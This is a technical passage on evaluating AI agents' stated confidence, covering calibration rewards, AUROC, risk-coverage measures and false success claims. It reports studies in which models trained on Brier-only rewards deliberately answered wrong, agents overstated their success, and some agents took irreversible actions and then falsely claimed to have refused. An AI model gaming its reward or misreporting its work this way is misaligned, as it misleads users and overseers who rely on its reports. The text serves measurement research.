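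In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on mathematics and reading questions. When the only reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score, the model learned to answer almost every question wrong, giving at most three correct answers in 10,000.

The effect can be milder. In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward based only on the Brier score. Its accuracy on test questions from its training domains fell from 37.2% to 13.1%, while its ECE of 0.060 was the lowest of all the methods they compared. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, rose from 45.3% to 55.0% with the same kind of reward, but to 66.6% with a reward for correctness alone.

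### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = y − (c − y)²

An honest agent's expected reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with the chance of success. The agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its honest confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove this, and show that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if they are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so an agent scored with it can expect a higher reward for failing deliberately than for making an honest attempt.

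If the Brier term counts twice as much as correctness, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative for any p below one half. An agent that expects to fail more often than not therefore does better by giving up, for a reward of 0. Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of HotpotQA with some of the texts removed; its questions require combining facts from several texts. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, double weighting cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to 0. With RLCR's equal weighting, the same model stayed within about two percentage points of its accuracy under the correctness reward on every set.

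Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe in general. The reward must be proper, and a right answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with equally little confidence. RLCR only just meets the second condition, since both answers earn 0.

RLCR's reward prepares a model for a user whose confidence threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t. In one version of its scoring, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model answers whenever its confidence c is above t, adding up its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for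 a wrong one, which is half of RLCR's reward.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from each. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. They compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

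| Training | Correct answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR brought the ECE close to 0 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it reported 100% confidence on every question.

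RLCR looks less impressive by Brier score than by ECE. With 62.1% of answers correct, a constant forecast of 62.1% would score 0.235, so RLCR's 0.21 is a skill score of only about 0.1. Most of the improvement over the correctness reward came from stating confidence levels closer to the overall accuracy, and much less came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. On six unfamiliar question sets, RLCR's average ECE was still large at 0.21, but clearly better than the correctness-trained model's 0.46 and the untrained model's 0.40.

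Others have found the method harder to use. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. After 437 training steps, the model's average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%.

### From single answers to agents

These tests mostly covered single answers. When Xuan and colleagues used RLCR's reward to train the small search agent described in the previous section, its Brier score on NQ fell from 0.519 to 0.091, but its success rate roughly halved. The skill score doesn't reflect this loss either, so a reader also needs the success rate. The skill score rises from about −1.1 to about 0.5 because it compares the agent with a constant forecast for the same attempts, which now succeed less often.

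The expected reward may help explain the loss. If an agent has a 10% chance of success and reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is 0.1² = 0.01, barely more than the 0 for giving up. A correctness reward alone would give 0.1. An agent that starts out weak on hard questions therefore has little incentive to keep trying. Xuan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that learning is sensitive to how hard the training questions are because a right answer can earn as little as a wrong one. Reducing the Brier term to one third of its weight kept accuracy at 44.5%, but the Brier score was then 0.313.

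Hathidara extends the Brier reward to every step of an agent's run, scoring the agent's confidence at each step against the final outcome. Hathidara finds that the exact form of the reward matters little.

The most direct successor to RLCR is decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026). They argue that the two parts of RLCR's reward conflict when a model is overconfident. If the model is more confident when it is right, changes that make it right more often also tend to raise its already excessive confidence. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the stated confidence, so the model gains nothing on the confidence reward by deliberately answering badly.

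Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method. Across five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO averaged 60.8% correct with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench v5, the figures were 31.4% and 0.223 for DCPO, 26.7% and 0.231 for RLCR, and 32.0% and 0.393 for a correctness reward alone. DCPO therefore improved on RLCR mainly in accuracy and only slightly in calibration.

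Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the attempt's own outcome with the success rate of several attempts at the same question. With an equal mix, an agent that believes its chance of success is 0.7 would do best to state 0.85. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. Using only the success rate as the target would make it optimal to state an honest confidence for the question as a whole, but in Ma and colleagues' tests this raised the average ECE from 0.128 to 0.209.

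## AUROC: whether confidence separates successes from failures

ECE and the Brier score both depend on the exact numbers an agent states. AUROC depends only on their order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, give an equivalent formula that compares every success with every failure:

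AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 means every success has a higher confidence than every failure. Random confidence values score 0.5 on average, and a score below 0.5 means the agent tends to be more confident when it fails.

### Counting the pairs

Each of the three invented agents has 40 successes and 60 failures, so each has 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. Agent B's pairs divide as follows.

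| Confidence on the success | Confidence on the failure | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 35 × 45 = 1,575 | Right |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 35 × 15 = 525 | Tied |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 5 × 45 = 225 | Tied |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 5 × 15 = 75 | Wrong |

Agent B has 1,575 pairs in the right order, 750 tied and 75 in the wrong order, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125. Agent C sorts the tasks into the same two groups, so it has the same counts and AUROC. All of agent A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

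*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proposes calling an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 "substantial" and one between 0.5 and 0.65 "weak", but these labels are only a convention. AUROC compares the agent's confidence in pairs of one success and one failure. The two usually come from different tasks, so an agent can get a high AUROC just by recognizing which tasks are easy.

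AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the hit rate (the share of successes accepted) against the false alarm rate (the share of failures accepted) as a user lowers the confidence threshold for accepting work. A user who accepts agent B's work only when its confidence is 0.95 accepts 35 of the 40 successes and 15 of the 60 failures, for a hit rate of 0.875 and a false alarm rate of 0.25. The curve's other two points are (0, 0), where the user accepts nothing, and (1, 1), where the user accepts everything. The area under the straight lines joining these three points is 0.8125, which matches the result from counting pairs. Adding more failures of the same kind would not move this curve, because each axis counts only successes or only failures, but it would move a precision-recall curve.

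### Why AUROC cannot detect overconfidence

Agent B's stated confidences are far too high and agent C's are exactly right, but their AUROC is the same. Any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, which Gneiting and Walz list as a basic property. For example, halving or squaring every confidence would preserve the order of all 2,400 pairs. An agent that stated 0.99 on every failure and 1 on every success would have a perfect AUROC even if it failed nine times in ten. Gneiting and Walz therefore describe AUROC as a measure of potential predictive ability, and say that other methods are needed to judge a score's actual value in a given use.

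The change has to be strictly increasing, so that different numbers stay different. Rounding can break this rule. If agent B rounded its confidence to the nearest whole number, it would state 1 on every task, and its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

### Ties

Language models' confidence ratings fall on a few round numbers, as Dai and Wang found, so many ratings are tied. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-32B, which gave a confidence of exactly 95% on more than half of one set of sentences.

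When nearly all pairs are tied, AUROC depends on the few attempts for which the agent stated a different confidence. Suppose an agent states 1 on 97 of the 100 tasks and 0.5 on the other three, all of which it failed. Its AUROC is (40 × 3 + ½ × 40 × 57) / 2,400 = 0.525. This is slightly better than chance because the agent flagged three failures, but its confidence does not separate the other 57 failures from the successes. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Their AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and it came from the 3% to 13% of responses that were below the top of the scale.

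Some published formulas give no credit for ties. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only pairs in which the success has the strictly higher score, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define AUROC the same way. Under this rule, agent B's score drops from 0.8125 to 1,575 / 2,400 ≈ 0.656. Agent A's drops from 0.5 to 0, the same score as an agent that ranks every failure above every success. The agent that flagged three failures would get 0.05, while one that reported a different random number for each task would still average 0.5. An agent could also raise its score by adding a tiny random amount to each confidence, which would break ties without adding information.

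Half credit corresponds to joining the points on the curve with straight lines, and no credit corresponds to joining them with steps. Gneiting and Vogel defend straight lines because a user can reach any point on them by choosing at random. For example, someone who accepts all of agent B's work at 0.95 and a random half of its work at 0.75 can expect a hit rate of 0.9375 and a false alarm rate of 0.625, which is halfway along the upper line. But Merdjanovska and colleagues describe steps as the default for AUROC, so a study of agents that repeat the same few percentages should state which rule it used.

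Breaking ties with real information may not improve the ranking much either. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each written percentage with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the number of different values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630. Average AUROC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, but the finer numbers gave users many more thresholds to choose from.

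### Coding tasks, contracts and long repairs

Barkan and colleagues used AUROC in three experiments published in December 2025. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have both since been replaced by newer versions.

The first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each task without attempting it, then attempted it in a separate conversation. Models that can reason before answering made their estimates with reasoning turned off, because they could otherwise have solved the whole task in hidden reasoning first.

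All the models overestimated their success rate, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. The least capable Claude models had a low AUROC, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

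In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see all its earlier decisions and results, and was prompted to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

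Across the models, AUROC mostly rose a little between the first contract and the ninth, though it fell for several smaller models. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 greatly increased their profits, and Barkan and colleagues attribute most of the increase to accepting fewer contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, at first accepted far too many. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half and its profits had risen, but its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and its profit stayed near zero.

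The ROC curve explains how profit can rise without any gain in discrimination. With half the contracts solvable and equal stakes, the expected profit per contract offered is

0.5 × (hit rate − false alarm rate)

which is half the height of the curve above the diagonal at the point where the agent operates. An agent that accepts everything sits at the top right corner, where that height is zero however good its AUROC. If agent B sorted these contracts as well as it sorts its own tasks and accepted only those at 0.95, it would earn 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.25), or about $0.31 per offer. If it took its own numbers at face value, it would accept every contract, since both 0.95 and 0.75 are above the break-even chance of one half, and it would earn nothing. Sonnet 3.5 appears to have moved to a better point on a curve it already had. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, so some discrimination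 was necessary.

The models' caution also offset part of their overconfidence. Every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50% through the ninth contract, despite a history in which it could not do half the tasks. But the models accepted contracts only when they put their chance of success above 50%, so a modest drop in confidence led to a large drop in acceptances. Their decisions were close to rational given the probabilities they stated.

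However, Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts only from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for the two newest models. This excluded more than half of BigCodeBench, including every task that some models solved and others failed. Success may be easier to tell from failure on these tasks than in ordinary work, so the AUROC values are not comparable with those from the first experiment.

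The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to repair. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. They stated their confidence after each call and after submitting. When a model finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last stated confidence forward, so the AUROC at every step covers the same tasks.

Only four models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than at the first step, all from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks where they would succeed, which widened the gap between successes and failures, but their confidence on tasks they would fail then slowly caught up. Several of them recovered part of the loss when asked to reflect on the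 submitted repair. All the Sonnet models also became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others on either AUROC or overconfidence.

### Does ranking or calibration matter more?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue in their September 2026 position paper that ranking is less useful in deployment than probabilities that match actual success rates. A model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC, but the people and programs that rely on those numbers don't see a ranking. A user usually has to decide whether to trust a single answer. A user who knows only that agent B is more confident in one repair than in another can't tell that the repairs it rates at 95% succeed 70% of the time. In a chain of agents, a program may use the stated confidence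 to decide whether to act, ask for help or stop, and an overconfident mistake then passes into the next step.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates models' stated confidence by AUROC alone. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and using only AUROC keeps this from obscuring how much information the numbers carry.

The argument for putting ranking first is that someone else can correct the confidence scale afterwards. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that, for proper scoring rules in general, the best possible relabeling removes exactly the calibration part of the error, as the step from agent B to agent C shows for the Brier score. They recommend training classifiers to reduce the rest of the error first and then correcting calibration, which lowered total error on test data for several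 kinds of classifier.

Relabeling can also correct a reversed ranking. If agent C's two labels were swapped, its AUROC would be 0.1875, and swapping them back would restore it to 0.8125. Relabeling cannot help agent A, which would need new information about each task, such as from a test or a second reviewer.

The repair works only if past outcomes are available and future ones resemble them. Collecting enough past outcomes can be easy. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected confidence scores they had computed from models' token probabilities on mathematics questions, and as few as 50 checked answers were often enough. The resemblance is harder to ensure. Corrections fitted on one dataset or model often carried over unevenly to another, and even when a correction fitted on the first worked on the second, one fitted on the second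 did not necessarily work on the first.

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) studied coding agents, but the confidence came from a separate program that predicted each run's outcome. Cao trained and calibrated the program on some of ten agents working on SWE-bench Verified, then applied it to agents it had not seen. Its calibration errors differed little between most pairs of new agents, with two persistent exceptions. Even after Cao adjusted for differences in success rate, the program's predictions of success were off by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, and its predictions of failure were off by about 11 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Cao could not establish the same pattern on a second benchmark, TerminalBench.

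Agents might not correct their own overconfidence, since the models in the contract experiment stayed overconfident after seeing their own failures. Someone with a record of checked attempts can correct the agents' stated confidence, and AUROC is then the better guide to which agent to choose. A user without such a record needs the stated confidence to be calibrated already. An operator who replaces the model has the same need until enough of the new model's work has been checked.

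## Risk-coverage curves: how many failures remain when only confident work is accepted

AUROC covers every possible confidence threshold at once, but a user who accepts only an agent's more confident work has to choose one. Two numbers describe what the user gets. Coverage is the share of attempts the user accepts, and selective risk is the failure rate among those accepted:

coverage = accepted attempts / all attempts

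selective risk = accepted failures / accepted attempts

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. At full coverage the user accepts everything, so the curve always ends at the agent's overall failure rate. If the agent's confidence is informative, the curve starts lower.

A user who accepts only the higher-confidence group of agent B or agent C takes 50 of the 100 tasks, and 15 of those fail, which is a selective risk of 30% at 50% coverage. Accepting the other group as well adds 45 failures and raises the risk to 60% at full coverage. Agent A reports 0.4 confidence on every task, so a user who wants only some of its work has to choose at random, and the expected failure rate is 60% at any coverage.

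A user can also reach points between B's two groups by accepting a random selection of tasks from the lower group. Adding 25 of these tasks adds 22.5 expected failures, so 37.5 of the 75 accepted tasks are expected to fail, or 50%. A straight line between the two points would give 45%. Interpolating this way is correct on an ROC curve but understates the risk on a risk-coverage curve.

The user can accept work up to the highest coverage at which the curve is no higher than the tolerated failure rate. With a tolerance of 30%, that is half of B's or C's work. With a tolerance of 40%, it is 60 tasks, consisting of the confident 50 and a random ten of the rest, with 24 expected failures. No work from B or C is acceptable at a tolerance below 30%, and none from A is acceptable below 60%.

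Agents B and C have the same curve because the curve, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences. B's inflated confidences still matter to a user who sets the threshold without looking at past outcomes, because both of B's groups would pass a threshold of 0.7.

### The area under the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarizing the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage:

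AURC = (1/N) × Σ (failures among the k most confident attempts) / k

where k runs from 1 to N. Lower is better. Agent A's AURC is 0.60, and agents B and C have about 0.39.

If an agent sometimes fails, its AURC stays above 0 even when its confidence ranks every success above every failure, because the user eventually runs out of successes to accept. Here the best possible ordering puts all 40 successes first, so the risk is 0 up to 40% coverage and then climbs to 60%. Geifman and colleagues closely approximate the area under this ideal curve as 1 − s + s ln s, where s is the success rate, which gives 0.23 here. Subtracting 0.23 from the AURC gives the excess AURC, which is 0.37 for A and 0.16 for B and C.

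### The objection to AURC, and an alternative

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident failures. If the most confident attempt fails, the selective risk starts at 100%, and that one failure makes up a half, a third and then a quarter of the accepted work as the next three attempts are added. Among 100 attempts, a failure at the top of the confidence ranking adds about seven times as much to the AURC as a failure at rank 50.

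One proposed alternative divides the accepted failures by all attempts instead of by the accepted ones. This generalized risk is the chance that an attempt fails and the user accepts it. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, lies between 0 and ½, and lower is again better.

The AUGRC can be worked out by drawing two attempts at random. Let the first set the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the generalized risk is then the chance that the second attempt fails and ranks above the first, with ties counted as half. There are two ways this can happen:

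- Both attempts fail, with probability (1 − s)². The second is equally likely to rank above or below the first, so this contributes (1 − s)²/2.
- The first succeeds and the second fails, with probability s(1 − s). The failure outranks the success with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding them gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × s × (1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2

For agents B and C this is 0.1875 × 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.225, and for agent A it is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.30. The curve itself gives the same result. C's generalized risk rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.15 at half coverage, then in another to 0.60, and the area below the two lines is 0.0375 + 0.1875 = 0.225. (Traub and colleagues also describe the AUGRC as the chance that two random attempts both fail, or that one fails and has the higher confidence. That chance is actually twice the AUGRC, because it counts both orders of drawing.)

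Two more invented agents, with ten tasks each, show how the measures can disagree. Each agent's attempts are in order from most to least confident, with S for success and F for failure.

| Agent | Outcomes in order of confidence | Success rate | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | F S S S S S S F F F | 60% | 0.75 | 0.358 | 0.140 |
| E | S S S F F F F S S F | 50% | 0.68 | 0.317 | 0.205 |

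Agent D succeeds more often than agent E and ranks its attempts better, but E has the better AURC. D's first failure alone accounts for 0.29 of D's AURC of 0.358. The AUGRC can't favor the worse agent in this way, because it always improves when either the success rate or the AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

The choice of measure also matters on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six sets of images, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the sets. In one comparison, a method scored better on AURC even though it was less accurate and ranked its answers worse by confidence, because a few of the other method's most confident answers, on ambiguous or mislabeled images, counted as wrong. The same problem can arise in agent evaluations when a faulty test rejects correct work, since the agent may well have been confident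 in it.

This objection applies to averaging selective risk across thresholds, and Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk for judging a single threshold. Someone who plans to accept only the few percent of an agent's work with the highest confidence should care a great deal about failures in that work.

### Skill and self-knowledge in one number

The second term of the AUGRC formula, which depends only on how often the agent succeeds, makes up 0.18 of agent C's 0.225. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and states the same confidence every time has an AUGRC of 0.05, far better than C's, though its confidence is no help in finding the failures. A low AUGRC is therefore not evidence that an agent's confidence separates its failures from its successes. Traub and colleagues want the measure to reflect both this ability and the ability to complete tasks, since a user can avoid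 undetected failures either way.

Excess AURC still depends on the agent's success rate, s. For an agent that always reports the same confidence, it equals −s ln s, which is 0.37 when s is 40% and 0.09 when s is 90%, though the confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports risk-coverage curves for 16 agent systems that audited hospital records. In a typical case, the agent must decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical standard, and returns one of four verdicts with a percentage confidence. The figures below come from 375 cases per system.

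| System | Success rate | AUROC | AURC | Failure rate, all cases | Failure rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 0.169 | 24.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 0.203 | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 0.222 | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 0.219 | 33.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 0.261 | 29.1% | 25.5% |

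Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.4 have almost the same AURC for opposite reasons. Qwen had the best AUROC of all 16 systems but one of the lowest success rates, while GPT-5.4 succeeded more often but its confidence was a worse guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. Across the 16 systems, AURC correlated at −0.80 with the success rate, while AUROC had almost no correlation with it (−0.12). Chatrath and colleagues therefore report both.

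Confidence was useful for all five systems but far from sufficient. Even in the more confident half of the work, the lowest error rate among the five was about one verdict in six.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 succeed about equally often, so the difference in their curves comes from how well they rank their own work. Chatrath and colleagues estimated how many cases a human would have to review for the agent and reviewer together to get 76% right, assuming reviewers are right on 90% of the cases they see. When they applied their chosen thresholds to a separate set of cases, 29.6% of Sonnet 5's work went to review, compared with 39.2% of GPT-5.4's.

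### Tied confidences

Geifman and colleagues define AURC for confidences that are all different. With ties, the result depends on how the evaluator orders the tied attempts. If a program keeps them in the order of the results file, agent A's AURC could range from 0.23, the best possible, when the successes are listed first, to 0.91 when the failures are. Averaging over random orders gives the correct value of 0.60.

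Ties in confidence also limit which points on the curve a user can choose. In the clinical audits, Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and one of the Gemini models reported 100% confidence on 73% of cases. No threshold can accept exactly half of that model's work, so any figure for its most confident half depends on how the evaluator split the ties.

A model whose confidence scores rank its work better can still need more human review if its usable thresholds are far apart. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same success rate, and Qwen had the better AUROC and AURC. But to reach the 76% target, humans had to review 61.9% of Qwen's work and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary and brought the combined success rate to 87.4%. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a human.

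### Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same attempts

An operator might try many thresholds on a set of checked attempts and keep the one that accepts the most work within the tolerated failure rate. By chance, some thresholds will look safer than they are, and an operator who chooses this way tends to pick one of them. The failure rate measured on those same attempts is then too optimistic.

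Chatrath and colleagues avoided this by choosing each threshold on 375 cases and testing it on 375 others. A threshold passed if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on the combined success rate reached the target. Over a range of targets, only 46% of thresholds passed when the success rate on the first set of cases just had to meet the target, but 95% passed when it had to exceed the target by five percentage points. The 46% is low partly because of chance in choosing the threshold, and partly because a system that exactly meets a target will usually have a lower bound below it. GLM-5.2, for example, reached 76.2% on the new cases against a target of 76%, but its lower bound was 72.5%.

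Another approach puts a guaranteed limit on the failure rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their algorithm takes a target risk and an allowed chance of error, then searches for a threshold whose upper bound on selective risk meets the target. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simple version for confidences stated in words:

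1. Fix 101 candidate thresholds in advance, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.
2. For each, compute an upper confidence limit on the failure rate among accepted answers, allowing it a 0.05/101 chance of being too low.
3. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the tolerance, use the one that accepts the most.

Dividing by 101 corrects for examining 101 thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that this correction is valid. It also allows choosing the threshold on one set of attempts and testing it on another, which needs no correction. Both guarantees hold only if new attempts come from the same population and the system does not change.

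Guarantees also require a lot of data. If none of n accepted attempts fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for a single threshold is about 3/n, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes. Showing a failure rate below 5% takes 59 accepted attempts without a failure, or 149 with the correction for 101 thresholds. Agent C's higher-confidence group had 15 failures in 50 attempts, so its upper limit is about 42% even if the user fixed the threshold beforehand.

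Raising the threshold does not always make the accepted work safer. Agent D's most confident attempt failed, so accepting only that attempt gives a higher failure rate than accepting its seven most confident attempts. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, for this kind of risk, meeting the target on the calibration data is not enough to show that new cases will meet it.

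### When rejecting the work does not undo it

Coverage and selective risk don't measure what happens to the attempts a user rejects. Someone usually has to redo them and may also get them wrong. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%.

A user can reject a clinical report or a proposed code change before it does harm, but an agent may already have deleted files, sent messages or moved money by the time it states its final confidence. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair was feasible, and the other contained a reason to stop, such as conflicting instructions or a failed tool. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it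 contradicted each other. Reporting low confidence at the end would have warned the user but would not have restored the reservation.

Agents went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs on the tasks where they should have stopped. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. A user who counted these false refusals as rejected work would underestimate the harm.

For irreversible actions, the confidence threshold has to apply before each action. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tested a check of this kind, though a second, smaller model scored the agent's tool calls. Accepting only the highest-scoring half of the calls raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points on BFCL and 16 on xLAM, two collections of tool-use tasks. On tau2-bench, where the model scored whole conversations, the gain was 9.5 points.

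Evaluators can draw a risk-coverage curve from recorded runs alone if the user accepts or rejects the work only after the agent finishes, because moving the confidence threshold doesn't affect what the agent did. If a reviewer can stop or correct the agent midway, the rest of the run will be different. Chatrath and colleagues point out that evaluators then have to run or simulate the agent with the reviewer in place, which their own study did not do.

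## Rates of false success claims, and what they are divided by

Someone who accepts an agent's work whenever the agent says it is done will sometimes accept a failure. Counting these false success claims is easy once a check has settled the outcomes, but there are three reasonable things to divide the count by:

false claims per failed attempt = false claims / failed attempts

false claims per success claim = false claims / success claims

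false claims per attempt = false claims / all attempts

The rate per failed attempt is the chance that an agent reports a failure as a success. The rate per claim is how often a claim of success is wrong. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that fail but are reported as successes.

If a confidence of 0.5 or more counts as a claim, the three invented agents score as follows. The last column gives the share of true successes that the agent claims.

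| Agent | Claims | False claims | Per failed attempt | Per success claim | Per attempt | True successes claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| C | 50 | 15 | 25% | 30% | 15% | 87.5% |

The two previous sections used other names for these four percentages. At a single threshold, the rate per failed attempt is the false alarm rate, the rate per claim is the selective risk, the rate per attempt is the generalized risk, and the last column gives the hit rate. The rate per attempt equals the rate per failed attempt times the failure rate. For agent C, that is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

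### Lowering the rates without better self-knowledge

Agent A has the best possible score on two of the three rates because it never claims anything. An agent can also lower these two rates by withholding claims at random. If agent B withheld its claim on a random half of its tasks, it would make 50 claims, of which about 30 would be false. Its rate per failed attempt would fall from 100% to about 50%, and its rate per attempt from 60% to about 30%.

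If an agent that always claims success began withholding half its claims at random, the share of its failures that it claims as successes would fall from 100% to 50%. The share of its true successes that it claims would fall by the same amount, so a gap between the two shares is evidence that an agent can tell its successes from its failures. Agent C claims success on 87.5% of its successes and only 25% of its failures, a gap of 62.5 percentage points.

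If agent B stayed silent at random, its rate per claim would stay at about 60%, but easier tasks would lower it. An agent that always claims success has a rate per claim equal to its failure rate, so if it succeeds on 95% of tasks, only 5% of its claims are false. Because it also claims all its true successes, the useful comparison here is with its failure rate. An agent with 40 successes could also claim only the one it is surest of, which would leave it with no false claims but 39 unclaimed successes.

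Raising the threshold also lowers agent B's rates. At 0.8, it claims success on only the 50 tasks where it states 0.95, and every figure in its row matches agent C's.

### 616 false successes in customer service

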